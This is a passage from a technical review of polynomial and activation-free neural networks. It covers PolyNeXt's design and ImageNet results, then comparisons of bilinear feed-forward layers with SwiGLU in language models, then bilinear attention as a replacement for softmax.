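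Much of the accuracy comes from the layout itself, since a version with 73 million parameters whose mixers do nothing still reached 80.4% on ImageNet. The activation function also matters. The smallest ConvFormer reached 83.0% with StarReLU, 82.7% with GELU and 82.1% with ReLU. StarReLU, which both ConvFormer and CAFormer use, computes s·max(0, z)² + b with a learned scale s and shift b, so these standard networks already have an activation function that is quadratic for positive inputs.

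Wang and colleagues kept the MetaFormer layout and replaced the nonlinear parts. Their feed-forward module is a bilinear layer with LayerNorm between the product and the output matrix. Their convolution module works as follows:

1. A linear map mixes the channels at each position.
2. Two convolutions then process each channel separately. The coarse one takes 25 samples spread over a 9 × 9 area, and the fine one covers a 3 × 3 area. (In the first stage, the coarse one takes only nine samples, to save time.)
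3. The module reverses the order of the channels in the fine result and multiplies the two results entry by entry.
4. Another 3 × 3 convolution and a linear map produce the output, and LayerNorm follows.

Each product combines a value from a wide area with a value from the immediate neighborhood, usually from a different channel. Wang and colleagues chose the two areas and the reversed order so that the factors would differ. If they were identical, the product would be a square, which loses the sign of its input.

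CPolyNeXt, the counterpart of ConvFormer, uses this module in all four stages. APolyNeXt, the counterpart of CAFormer, replaces softmax attention with a polynomial version in the last two stages. Neither network uses activation functions, but both contain LayerNorm, so they are not fully polynomial.

### Keeping deep products stable

Repeated products can make values grow dangerously fast even when each layer only adds a product to its input. Suppose each layer computes x + s·x². With s = 1 and a starting value of 1, the first four layers give 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the fifth gives more than 3 million. A smaller s delays this growth but doesn't prevent it. With s = 0.1, the value is only 6.1 after ten layers but passes 16,000 after fifteen.

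Gradients, the derivatives that training uses to update the weights, have the same problem. In (Wx) ⊙ (Vx), the gradient for W contains Vx as a factor, and the gradient for V contains Wx, so large values in one factor cause large updates to the other's weights.

In *Sisyphus*, Garimella, Jha and Reagen (2021) saw this kind of growth when they replaced the ReLUs in deep networks with low-degree polynomials. With every method they tried, the values left the range where the polynomials behaved well and grew exponentially. The networks then either overflowed or approximated the originals poorly.

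LayerNorm is one of three ways PolyNeXt limits the growth. It rescales the values in each module, so the module's output no longer grows with the square of its input.

A bounded scale limits how much each sublayer f can change its input:

y = x + σ(λ)·f(x)

Each sublayer's scale is σ(λ), where λ is a single learned number and the sigmoid σ keeps the scale between 0 and 1. Because λ doesn't depend on the image, σ(λ) is a constant after training and can be merged into the neighboring weights, so the sigmoid is not an activation function. PolyNeXt groups its sublayers into cells of six or eight. In the two middle-sized models, the initial scales are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.27 for the first three sublayers in a cell and fall to 0.03 by the eighth, so the later sublayers change very little at the beginning of training.

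The third measure is a second skip connection. Each cell receives a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous two cells, s₀ ⊙ xₜ₋₂ + s₁ ⊙ xₜ₋₁, where s₀ and s₁ are learned vectors. LayerNorm rescales this sum before the cell processes it. The skip connection gives gradients a path around a whole cell.

These measures allowed Wang and colleagues to make the network much deeper. CPolyNeXt-S has 65 blocks, each with one mixer and one feed-forward module, while the ConvFormer of the same size has 18. The largest PolyNeXt has 96 blocks. It has as many channels in each stage as the corresponding ConvFormer, but the hidden layers inside its modules are much narrower, so each block has about a third as many weights.

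Wang and colleagues tested each choice on their smallest convolutional model, which has 6.4 million parameters and an accuracy of 80.2%.

| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Scales without the sigmoid, same starting values | −0.5 |
| Scales without the sigmoid, starting at 0.000001 | −0.8 |
| Scales without the sigmoid, starting at 1 | −12.8 |
| No second skip connection | −0.6 |
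| No LayerNorm before each cell | −0.4 |
| Two wider blocks per cell instead of three | −0.7 |
| One much wider block per cell | −1.5 |

When the scales started at 1, the network barely learned until late in training. The other changes had modest effects, so starting with small contributions from each sublayer matters most.

### Accuracy at equal size

The table gives ImageNet accuracy for networks trained without extra images. The speeds are for one RTX 4090 graphics card.

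| Network | Blocks | Parameters | Operations per image | Accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 18 | 27 million | 3.9 billion | 83.0% | 2,325 |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 65 | 26 million | 4.8 billion | 83.9% | 1,032 |
| ConvFormer-S36 | 36 | 40 million | 7.6 billion | 84.1% | 1,369 |
| CPolyNeXt-B | 84 | 40 million | 8.5 billion | 84.7% | 657 |
| ConvFormer-M36 | 36 | 57 million | 12.8 billion | 84.5% | 975 |
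| CPolyNeXt-L | 96 | 57 million | 12.6 billion | 84.9% | 474 |
| CAFormer-S18 | 18 | 26 million | 4.1 billion | 83.6% | 1,807 |
| APolyNeXt-S | 65 | 26 million | 5.3 billion | 84.3% | 917 |
| CAFormer-S36 | 36 | 39 million | 8.0 billion | 84.5% | 1,019 |
| APolyNeXt-B | 84 | 41 million | 9.3 billion | 84.9% | 580 |
| CAFormer-M36 | 36 | 56 million | 13.2 billion | 85.2% | 761 |
| APolyNeXt-L | 96 | 57 million | 13.3 billion | 85.2% | 447 |

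At equal size, the polynomial network is more accurate in five pairs and ties in the sixth. Most of these leads are too large to be noise. In *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations*, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025) trained a similar standard network, ConvNeXt-T, five times with different random seeds, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.07 points.

The polynomial models' lead shrinks as the networks grow, from 0.9 to 0.4 points for the convolutional pairs and from 0.7 to zero for the hybrids. Computation explains part of this, since the small polynomial models use 23% and 29% more operations than their counterparts, while the large ones use about the same number. Interpolating between the two smaller ConvFormers gives an accuracy of roughly 83.3% at 4.8 billion operations, which would reduce CPolyNeXt-S's lead from 0.9 to 0.6 points.

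Wang and colleagues also tested the trained networks on harder images. They used ImageNet-C, the set of damaged images on which MONet did well, and three other sets. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard networks misclassify, ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings.

| Network | ImageNet-C error | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
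|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFormer-S18 | 51.7 | 25.3% | 48.7% | 35.2% |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 47.9 | 35.1% | 49.4% | 37.8% |
| CAFormer-M36 | 42.6 | 45.6% | 51.7% | 39.6% |
| APolyNeXt-L | 42.9 | 49.2% | 54.0% | 41.8% |

The largest hybrids are equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet, but APolyNeXt-L is 2.2 to 3.6 points better on three of the harder sets and slightly worse on ImageNet-C. The gains may come from PolyNeXt's stronger regularization, which can help with unfamiliar images, rather than from the products. None of these tests involves deliberate attacks on the network.

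CPolyNeXt-S and APolyNeXt-S also did well on segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. On ADE20K, which has 150 categories, they scored 50.6 and 49.9 for overlap between the predicted and true regions. ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 had scored 48.6 and 48.9 in Yu and colleagues' earlier tests. APolyNeXt-S needed a limit on the size of its gradients to train, but the convolutional CPolyNeXt-S did not.

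A small version with 5.5 million parameters also did well with less data, reaching 74.0% on Tiny ImageNet, about 10 points more than DTTN. However, the standard networks in that comparison were old or weak, and Wang and colleagues did not train a ConvFormer on the same data.

### Putting activation functions back

CPolyNeXt differs from ConvFormer in depth, skip connections and training, as well as in activation functions. To isolate the effect of the activation functions, Wang and colleagues put GELU back into CPolyNeXt-T and kept the rest of the design.

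| Change | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard feed-forward layer with GELU | −0.1 to −0.4 |
| Standard separable convolution with GELU | −0.9 |
| GELU on one factor of the product | −0.4 |
| GELU on both factors | −0.6 |
| GELU after the product | −1.0 |
| Sum instead of product | −22.3 |

The feed-forward result is this study's most direct evidence on bilinear layers. In a deep image model, a bilinear layer matched or slightly outperformed a standard layer with GELU, which also needed learning-rate warmup and an extra LayerNorm. In APolyNeXt-T, replacing the standard layer with a bilinear one lowered the score by 0.3 points.

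The 0.9 points for the convolution module are harder to interpret because the standard convolution also lacks the combination of a coarse and a fine area. Removing the coarse branch alone lowered the score by 0.5 points.

Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to the gradients. GELU is nearly flat for most negative inputs, so it blocks the gradient there. When applied to one factor, it blocks one path; when applied to both factors, it blocks each path separately; and when applied after the product, it blocks both paths at once. This explanation fits the order of the losses, but they do not report measuring the gradients. They also tuned the training settings for products, which may have put the versions with GELU at a disadvantage.

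The effect doesn't hold for all product networks, since an activation function on one factor helped in Ma and colleagues' DemoNet and Shazeer's language models. PolyNeXt shows that activation functions can be unnecessary in a network built around products, but not that they are generally harmful.

Wang and colleagues take the 22.3-point drop in accuracy as confirmation that the link between the two gradients is essential. A simpler explanation is that the network becomes nearly linear, as DemoNet did when it used sums and no activation functions. Its accuracy of 57.9% is surprisingly high for a nearly linear network, which suggests that LayerNorm supplies a good deal of nonlinearity.

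### Was training the obstacle?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for earlier polynomial networks was unstable training, not the range of functions they could represent. The evidence supports some steps of this argument better than others.

They infer high capacity from the high degree of deep networks, but this is weak support because degree overstates a network's flexibility. Activation-free Π-nets provide better evidence because they fit all their training images, but they also overfit, which is a second obstacle. In their 2025 survey, Chrysos and colleagues guessed that strong regularization would improve polynomial networks, and PolyNeXt uses a lot of it.

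Wang and colleagues regard the need for regularization as a further sign of high capacity, but it could also result from depth. One of their methods is stochastic depth, which skips random sublayers during training, and they based its rate on the next larger MetaFormer model. A network with 65 blocks may need a higher rate than one with 18, whatever its nonlinearity.

The claim that depth makes products unstable has the strongest support. PolyNeXt nearly failed to train when its scales started at 1, and a constant rate of dropout, which sets random entries to zero, made its numbers overflow. Other groups found that polynomials work when their values are kept under control. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim replaced GELU in ConvNeXt-T with a learned cubic polynomial applied to each number. They chose the starting coefficients so that, on average, values and gradients would neither grow nor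 shrink from layer to layer. Over five runs each, the cubic network averaged 82.22% and the GELU network 82.06%. In *ULD-Net*, Xie, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained fully polynomial networks on ImageNet, and they also credit their success to controlling the values, which they did with a polynomial form of normalization.

Earlier networks stayed shallow and wide to avoid instability, which explains only part of their accuracy gap. The largest DTTN has 56 multiplications in sequence, more than the 36 sublayers of ConvFormer-S18, but was less accurate. PolyNeXt also outperformed two larger earlier networks when it was made shallow and wide. The version with one wide block per cell has only 12 blocks but reached 78.7%, compared with 77.9% for DTTN-T and 77.0% for MONet-T. Removing either the second skip connection or the LayerNorm before each cell left PolyNeXt's accuracy at 79.6% or more.

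Much of the improvement over those networks must therefore have come from the new modules, the MetaFormer layout and the training settings. Instability was only one of several obstacles those networks faced, and limited capacity was probably not among them.

### Speed, training settings and scale

PolyNeXt is less than 60% as fast as the standard network of the same size in every pair, and less than half as fast in the convolutional pairs. At similar speeds, the standard networks are more accurate. CPolyNeXt-S processes 1,032 images per second at 83.9% accuracy, while ConvFormer-M36 processes 975 at 84.5%. CAFormer-S36 is both faster and more accurate than APolyNeXt-S. The smallest polynomial model is about as fast as ConvFormer-S18 but less accurate, at 80.2% compared with 83.0%. These standard networks have 1.5 to 4 times as many parameters, so PolyNeXt is better suited to uses where storage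 is limited than to those that need speed.

The slowdown comes from depth more than from multiplication. NAFNet ran 9% faster than the same network with GELU and ordinary channel attention. When Chen and colleagues doubled its depth from 36 to 72 blocks and narrowed it to keep the number of operations equal, the time to process a small image rose from 39 to 74 milliseconds. A GPU has to finish each layer before it starts the next, and narrow layers give it less to do in parallel.

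PolyNeXt uses less memory than ConvFormer and CAFormer when it runs. Wang and colleagues report a saving of 30–45%, but their measurements for the pairs in the table give 14–30%.

The lead may also come from the training settings. PolyNeXt used batches of 1,024 images instead of ConvFormer's 4,096, its own learning rates, and dropout that rose during training to between 0.4 and 0.7 in all but the smallest models. It also used a running average of the weights, which Yu and colleagues mention only for later fine-tuning. To test how much the settings mattered, Wang and colleagues swapped them between the small models. They first retrained ConvFormer-S18 and CAFormer-S18 with their original settings, which gave 82.9% and 83.5%.

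| Network | Settings from the other design | Effect on accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CPolyNeXt-S | optimizer | −0.2 |
| APolyNeXt-S | optimizer | −0.4 |
| ConvFormer-S18 | optimizer | collapse to about 6% |
| ConvFormer-S18 | regularization | +0.1 |
| CAFormer-S18 | optimizer | −0.4 |
| CAFormer-S18 | regularization | −0.3 |
| CAFormer-S18 | both | −0.3 |

With ConvFormer's optimizer settings, CPolyNeXt-S would still reach 83.7%, well above ConvFormer's best result of 83.0%. Its own optimizer settings therefore explain little of its lead, while ConvFormer, the network with activation functions, could not tolerate a change of optimizer. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' warning that their recipe doesn't transfer directly to standard pipelines. The table has no test of PolyNeXt with ConvFormer's regularization, so it doesn't show how much PolyNeXt depends on its own.

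Wang and colleagues also compared the modules at equal depth by putting their convolution and attention modules into CAFormer-S18 without changing its layout, training settings, or numbers of parameters and operations. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 0.3 points, so the modules can match the standard ones without a deep, narrow network around them. The gains are close to the variation between random seeds and may come from the additional small convolutions in the new modules. The feed-forward sublayers kept their activation functions, so the experiment did not test an activation-free network.

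None of these results go beyond 57 million parameters or the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. At about 100 million parameters, ConvFormer and CAFormer reach 84.8% and 85.5%, and Yu and colleagues raised these figures to 87.0% and 87.4% by first training on about 14 million images. CPolyNeXt-L, with 84.9%, exceeds this larger ConvFormer when ConvFormer is trained without the extra images, but no PolyNeXt has matched the larger CAFormer. APolyNeXt's lead over CAFormer had disappeared by 57 million parameters, so it is unclear which would be more accurate with more parameters or more data.

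## Bilinear layers in language models: the measured cost

PolyNeXt removed softmax attention along with the activation functions. Language model researchers have mostly tested a smaller change, keeping the softmax and normalization and making only the feed-forward sublayers bilinear. With the same number of weights and equal data, the bilinear layer has had a lower loss than the original transformer's ReLU layer and up to 1.2% higher loss than SwiGLU, the most common choice today. The models compared were small, and nobody appears to have published a comparison above 1.1 billion parameters.

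### Six feed-forward layers

Each layer below computes a hidden vector and multiplies it by an output matrix P. The last two columns give the value of one hidden unit when its entry in Wx is 3 and its entry in Vx is either 2 or −2.

| Layer | Hidden vector | Vx = 2 | Vx = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, Wx) | 3 | 3 |
| GLU | (Wx) ⊙ σ(Vx) | 2.64 | 0.36 |
| ReGLU | (Wx) ⊙ max(0, Vx) | 6 | 0 |
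| GEGLU | (Wx) ⊙ GELU(Vx) | 5.86 | −0.14 |
| SwiGLU | (Wx) ⊙ Swish(Vx) | 5.28 | −0.72 |
| Bilinear | (Wx) ⊙ (Vx) | 6 | −6 |

The ReLU layer has no matrix V, so its value is the same in both columns. "GLU" refers to both the whole family and its original member, which uses a sigmoid.

For positive Vx, the bilinear unit behaves much like ReGLU, GEGLU and SwiGLU. For negative Vx, those three output little or nothing, while the bilinear unit outputs the full product with its sign reversed. Writing a for the entry of Wx and z for the entry of Vx, an identity separates what the Swish contributes:

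a·Swish(z) = ½az + ½az·tanh(z/2)

The term ½az is half the output of a bilinear unit. The other term, ½a·z·tanh(z/2), stays the same when z changes sign. For large positive z the two add up to nearly az, and for large negative z they nearly cancel. In ReGLU, abs(z) replaces z·tanh(z/2), and GEGLU uses a similar curve. The activation function therefore lets a unit switch off over half of its input space, whereas a bilinear unit outputs zero only where one of its weighted sums is exactly zero.

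*PowLU* (2026) points out that SwiGLU's output grows quadratically for large inputs, and links this growth to extreme values inside language models during training. SwiGLU models therefore already have this problem, although a bilinear layer has it for negative z as well as positive.

Two SwiGLU units with opposite gate weights and opposite output weights can reproduce one bilinear unit exactly, because Swish(z) − Swish(−z) = z. A single SwiGLU unit can approximate a bilinear unit arbitrarily closely on a bounded region. Multiplying its gate weights by a small number h and its output weights by 2/h gives az·(1 + tanh(hz/2)), which approaches the bilinear product az as h shrinks. The best SwiGLU network of a given size therefore fits its training data at least as well as the best bilinear one. A bilinear network could still perform better in practice if it is easier to train, but the experiments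 mostly measure how much SwiGLU's extra flexibility helps.

The exact shape of the gate seems to have very little effect on the loss. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) replaced the Swish with MemGLU, a gate that does not keep growing for large positive inputs. The loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million, and the direction was the same for all three random seeds at each size. Removing the activation function has usually raised the loss by more than these amounts.

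### The 2020 comparison

Shazeer ran the experiment that most later work on these layers cites. It used the base version of T5, a transformer in which an encoder reads a text with gaps and a decoder fills them in. The encoder and decoder had 12 layers each, with vectors of width 768. Training used C4, a large collection of web text, in batches of 128 examples with 512 input tokens and 114 output tokens each. Over 524,288 steps, the model was scored on about 7.7 billion output tokens. The layers with three matrices had a smaller hidden size so that every model had the same number of weights.

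To measure the variation between runs, Shazeer also trained four models of each kind for an eighth as long. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over those runs.

| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.997 (0.005) | 1.677 |
| GELU | 1.983 (0.005) | 1.679 |
| Swish | 1.994 (0.003) | 1.683 |
| GLU | 1.982 (0.006) | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | 1.960 (0.005) | 1.648 |
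| ReGLU | 1.953 (0.003) | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | 1.944 (0.010) | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | 1.942 (0.004) | 1.633 |

The bilinear layer performed better than ReLU, the standard layer of its day, and slightly worse than the gated layers that replaced ReLU. Its final loss was 0.029 lower than ReLU's and 0.012 higher than SwiGLU's. The corresponding perplexities were 5.20 for the bilinear layer, 5.35 for ReLU and 5.13 for SwiGLU. The bilinear layer therefore achieved about 70% of SwiGLU's 0.041 improvement over ReLU without using an activation function.

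The bilinear layer's lead over ReLU is several times larger than the variation between runs. Its deficit against SwiGLU is less certain. The deficit was 0.016 in the short runs, nearly three times its standard error, but the long runs were not repeated. If long runs vary as much as short ones, two of them would often differ by 0.011 by chance.

The bilinear layer beat the sigmoid version by 0.015 in the transformer, whereas in the convolutional networks of Dauphin and colleagues the sigmoid version was better by about 20 points of perplexity. Shazeer offered no explanation for any of these results and credited them to "divine benevolence".

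After pretraining, Shazeer trained each model further on a mixture of language-understanding tasks. The last column gives the standard deviation across runs in the original T5 experiments.

| Benchmark | ReLU | Bilinear | SwiGLU | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average score | 83.80 | 83.79 | 84.36 | 0.24 |
| SuperGLUE, average score | 72.76 | 73.81 | 74.56 | 0.42 |
| SQuAD, exact answers | 83.18 | 83.82 | 83.42 | 0.34 |

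The bilinear layer tied with ReLU on GLUE, fell between the other two on SuperGLUE, and had the highest exact-answer score of all eight layers on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. These scores are noisy. Each model had only one such training run, and the table reports the best checkpoint for each task, which favors lucky fluctuations.

### The same layer under the name LiGLU

A year later, Narang and colleagues tested the bilinear layer among other transformer modifications. They called it LiGLU because the gate is a plain linear map. Their models had 223 million parameters, and they trained each design five times on the short schedule and once at full length.

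| Layer | Loss after 65,536 steps | Loss after 524,288 steps | SuperGLUE | Translation (BLEU) | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.182 (0.005) | 1.838 | 71.66 | 26.62 | 3.50 |
| GLU | 2.174 (0.003) | 1.814 | 74.20 | 27.12 | 3.59 |
| ReGLU | 2.145 (0.004) | 1.803 | 76.17 | 27.02 | 3.57 |
| Bilinear | 2.149 (0.005) | 1.798 | 75.34 | 26.53 | 3.59 |
| GEGLU | 2.130 (0.006) | 1.792 | 75.96 | 26.87 | 3.55 |
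| SwiGLU | 2.127 (0.003) | 1.789 | 76.00 | 27.02 | 3.53 |

The order is the same as in 2020, except that the bilinear layer ends slightly ahead of ReGLU, and SwiGLU slightly ahead of GEGLU. The bilinear layer's final loss is 0.040 lower than ReLU's and 0.009 higher than SwiGLU's. This confirms the 2020 results less strongly than an independent study would, because Shazeer was a coauthor and both studies used T5 code, the same kind of task and the same dataset.

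In both studies the bilinear layer's deficit against SwiGLU shrank during training, from 0.016 to 0.012 in the first and from 0.022 to 0.009 in the second. This may mean that the bilinear layer learns somewhat more slowly rather than settling at a worse level. But the final figures come from single runs, and its lead over ReLU changed by a similar amount in opposite directions in the two studies.

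The results on tasks are mixed. The bilinear layer beat ReLU by 3.7 points on SuperGLUE, but that lead probably owes more to a poor ReLU run than to the products, because a plain GELU layer with the same final loss as ReLU scored 75.79. On English-to-German translation, where the models had no pretraining, the bilinear layer was the only gated design that failed to beat ReLU. It scored only 0.09 points below ReLU, but half a point below SwiGLU.

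### Equal data and equal time

Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with a decoder-only transformer, the type behind current chatbots. It had six layers, vectors of width 512, a hidden size of 2,048 and about 30 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a dataset of synthetic stories in simple English. The three types of layer they compared use matrices of the same shapes, so they have equal numbers of weights without any adjustment.

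| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

With equal data, the bilinear model's loss is 0.016 higher than SwiGLU's, and SwiGLU reaches the bilinear model's final loss in 6% fewer passes through the data. With equal training time, the difference disappears. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the bilinear layer has little disadvantage when data is abundant, but they warn in a footnote that better code, such as fused kernels, might change this.

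The warning in the footnote deserves more emphasis. For the two models to tie at equal time, each SwiGLU step must have taken about 6% longer than a bilinear step. That is a large slowdown for one elementwise function to cause alongside three matrix multiplications. In tests by Narang and colleagues, the bilinear model completed only 1.7% more steps per second than SwiGLU. At that ratio, SwiGLU would keep most of its advantage at equal time.

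Software for SwiGLU also continues to improve. According to *Deep Kernel Fusion for Transformers* (2026), a simple implementation sends four operations to the graphics processor, while two widely used serving systems send two. Fusing them into one operation sped up text generation by up to 13.2%. The same technique would work for a bilinear layer, but leaving the Swish out of the fused code saves almost no time, because the processor has already loaded the Swish's inputs.

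Pearce and colleagues report the same pattern at every size they tried, but they give figures for only one size and do not report variation between seeds. TinyStories is also a narrow test, since its vocabulary and plots are limited by design.

On an even smaller model, there was almost no difference between bilinear layers and SwiGLU. *TriPLU* (Zhang, 2026) trained two-layer transformers with 282,240 parameters to predict TinyStories one character at a time. Over three seeds, the average loss was 1.1026 with bilinear layers and 1.1017 with SwiGLU, and the speeds were 347,500 and 343,900 characters per second. Each run went through a one-million-byte training text about ten times, which is far from how people train useful models.

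Zhang was mainly interested in layers of higher degree. A layer that multiplies three linear maps of the input, with fewer hidden units to keep the number of weights equal, reached 1.0637, and one that multiplies four reached 1.0780. Two factors may therefore not be the best number for an activation-free layer, but the evidence is weak. Zhang multiplied the cubic layer's output by 5, a constant chosen in earlier trials, and the quartic layer's by 25, but mentions no such tuning for the bilinear layer. With 7.1 million parameters, the cubic layer beat SwiGLU at a very low learning rate, but SwiGLU did better in shorter tests at higher learning rates.

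The only available evidence at about 500 million parameters is informal. It comes from four models trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, which combined either bilinear or SwiGLU feed-forward layers with either softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of feed-forward layer made almost no difference to how much data a model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The polynomial variants had done much worse in runs at the size of the smallest GPT-2. The contrast between the two sizes does not show that these variants improve with scale, because the training code was tuned for standard attention at the smaller size and may have favored the standard model.

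### Removing the gate from a trained model

A bilinear language model does not have to be trained from scratch. The Swish function has a parameter β, and

z·σ(βz) = ½z + ½z·tanh(βz/2).

Lowering β from its usual value of 1 to 0 removes the tanh term and leaves ½z, so the layer becomes bilinear. The factor of ½ can be merged into the output matrix. For an input of −2, the gate's value is −0.24 at β = 1, −0.54 at β = 0.5 and −1 at β = 0. The method also works for models with GEGLU layers, because Swish with β = 1.7 is close to GELU.

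Pearce and colleagues applied this to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily to 0 over 120 million tokens of FineWeb, then trained the bilinear model on another 280 million. Because TinyLlama's original training data was different, the loss would have changed somewhat anyway. To allow for this, they trained a second copy on the same text with its gate intact.

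At the end, the bilinear model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the gated copy's, and the gap was still closing. The conversion ran on a single graphics card and used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training, which makes it practical for people who want a bilinear model in order to analyse its weights.

A loss gap of 0.05 is not a small difference in quality. It is three times the largest gap between bilinear and SwiGLU models trained from scratch, although the loss scales differ. Under the re-estimated Chinchilla law, unlimited data would lower the loss of a standard model trained on 3 trillion tokens by only slightly more than 0.05. Pearce and colleagues tried only one schedule and expected a better one and longer training to reduce the gap.

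Longer training is the more promising of the two. In an earlier test on the same model, *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) compared fading the gate out gradually with setting β to 0 at the start. Both versions had reached the same loss after about 105 million tokens, and further training lowered it. The network apparently recovers from the sudden change, so the schedule's details may matter little. Neither test shows whether the loss would eventually match the original model's, or how the conversion affects performance on tasks.

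### Evidence from larger models

Larger studies have compared SwiGLU with close relatives of the bilinear layer, but not with the bilinear layer itself. The most relevant is squared ReLU, max(0, z)², which is a ReGLU layer in which W and V are the same matrix. It needs only two matrices, so it can have more hidden units for the same number of weights.

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens. Average accuracy on their 12 benchmarks was 48.3% for both SwiGLU and GEGLU and 48.8% for squared ReLU. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 points, and squared ReLU's lead was not significant after they corrected for the number of designs tested. In *ParGLU* (2026), squared ReLU also did better than SwiGLU, with a loss of 3.048 compared with 3.064. That test used one seed and a mixture-of-experts model with 75 million parameters, in which each token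 passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward sublayers.

Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, found the opposite order. Their models also use a mixture of experts, combine attention with a recurrent type of layer, and keep the vectors inside the network at length one. They trained models of six sizes, from 1 billion parameters on 88 billion tokens to 30 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. SwiGLU had the lower loss at every size, and its advantage grew from 0.42% at the smallest size to 0.99% at the largest in training loss, and from 0.38% to 0.82% on held-out text.

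They estimate that a 1% lower loss at the largest model size is equivalent to 20–25% of the pretraining. SwiGLU was up to 5% slower, which leaves a net gain of 15–20%. In the TinyStories experiment, a 1.2% difference in loss was equivalent to only 6% of the training data. The same percentage gap therefore takes a larger share of training to close as models improve.

The disagreement about squared ReLU may come from differences in model size, normalization or training recipe. Size and data grew together in the runs by Loshchilov and Ginsburg, so we can't tell which of them widened the gap. Their result also contrasts with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who found a steady benefit from a set of improvements, including the activation function, in models of at most 29 million parameters. For bilinear layers, a gap of 0.5–1.2% at 30 to 220 million parameters is therefore a poor predictor of the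 gap in a model a hundred times larger. It could shrink, as it did during training in the two T5 studies, or grow, as it did for squared ReLU.

The stability of bilinear layers at large scale is also untested. *PowLU* reports that SwiGLU produces extreme values and proposes a replacement designed to produce fewer of them, which performed competitively with SwiGLU in models of 7.9 billion and 124 billion parameters. Because bilinear layers have squared growth on both sides of zero, while SwiGLU has it on only one, large bilinear models could be harder to train.

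### What deployed models use

SwiGLU remains the most widely adopted gated layer in large language models, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. Gemma and version 1.1 of T5 use a GELU gate (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, 2026). Nvidia's Nemotron-3 has no gate and uses squared ReLU. None of these families uses a bilinear layer, but they all appeared by the end of 2025, and newer models may differ.

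Developers who care only about performance have little reason to try a bilinear layer. The Swish adds no weights, takes one or two percent of the training time in reasonably efficient code, and has lowered the loss in every published comparison with a bilinear layer, though only very slightly in the smallest. The case for accepting a slightly higher loss depends on what people can learn from a bilinear layer's weights.

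## Removing softmax and normalization as well

A transformer with bilinear feed-forward layers has no activation functions, but it still isn't a polynomial, because its softmax and normalization divide by numbers that depend on the input. Researchers have found replacements for both. In image recognition, a fully polynomial network has come within 0.3 points of a standard network of the same size. The evidence from language models is much more limited.

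### What one division prevents

Two polynomial layers can be combined algebraically into a single polynomial. If the first computes h = x₁x₂ and the second computes 3h², together they compute 3x₁²x₂², and the coefficient 3 depends only on the weights. If a normalization step between them divides h by a number r, the coefficient becomes 3/r², which changes with the input, and finding r generally requires running the network. Softmax causes the same problem, because every attention weight depends on the scores of all the tokens.

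This matters little for someone who studies one bilinear layer at a time, but it blocks calculations that span several layers. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues developed a method for comparing two networks from their weights, and they say its main limitation is that it applies only to polynomial networks.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, has a similar problem with division, square roots and exponentials. The server can only approximate them with polynomials that are accurate over a limited range. The standard version of MONet would still need such approximations because each of its blocks contains LayerNorm, although Cheng and colleagues present encryption as a reason to build MONet and describe the network as using only multilinear operations.

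### Bilinear attention

Standard attention turns the score q·k into a weight with an exponential and a division. Bilinear attention gives each token two queries, q and q′, and two keys, k and k′. The weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = (qᵢ·kⱼ)(q′ᵢ·k′ⱼ),

and the output for token i is the sum of aᵢⱼvⱼ over the tokens j, where vⱼ is the value vector of token j. The simplest version uses the same query and key twice, which squares the score. Two separate pairs are more flexible, partly because the weight can then be negative, so a token can subtract another token's value as well as add it.

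These weights don't sum to one, so the output can grow with the number of tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens limits this growth and keeps the formula polynomial for any given sequence length, because the divisor doesn't depend on what the tokens contain.

A product of two scores is also less selective than an exponential. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and 999 others each have a score of 1. Softmax gives the relevant token 89% of the total weight, while squaring the scores gives it only 9%. Raising them to the fourth power gives it 91%. A model with bilinear attention can compensate by learning scores close to zero for irrelevant tokens. But it cannot become more selective by doubling every score, as a softmax model can, because doubling leaves each token's share unchanged under any power.

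### A cost that grows linearly with length

Softmax attention over n tokens computes n² weights, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Bilinear attention can avoid this because a product of two dot products is itself a dot product of longer vectors:

(q·k)(q′·k′) = (q ⊗ q′)·(k ⊗ k′).

Here q ⊗ q′ lists every product of an entry of q with an entry of q′, so it has d² entries if each vector has d. For example, let q = (1, 2), k = (3, 1), q′ = (2, 0) and k′ = (1, 4). The dot products q · k and q′ · k′ are 5 and 2, and their product is 10. The longer vectors q ⊗ q′ and k ⊗ k′ are (2, 0, 4, 0) and (3, 12, 1, 4), and their dot product is also 10.

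The sums can now be done in a different order:

1. For each token j, multiply every entry of kⱼ ⊗ k′ⱼ by every entry of vⱼ. This gives a table of d² × d numbers.
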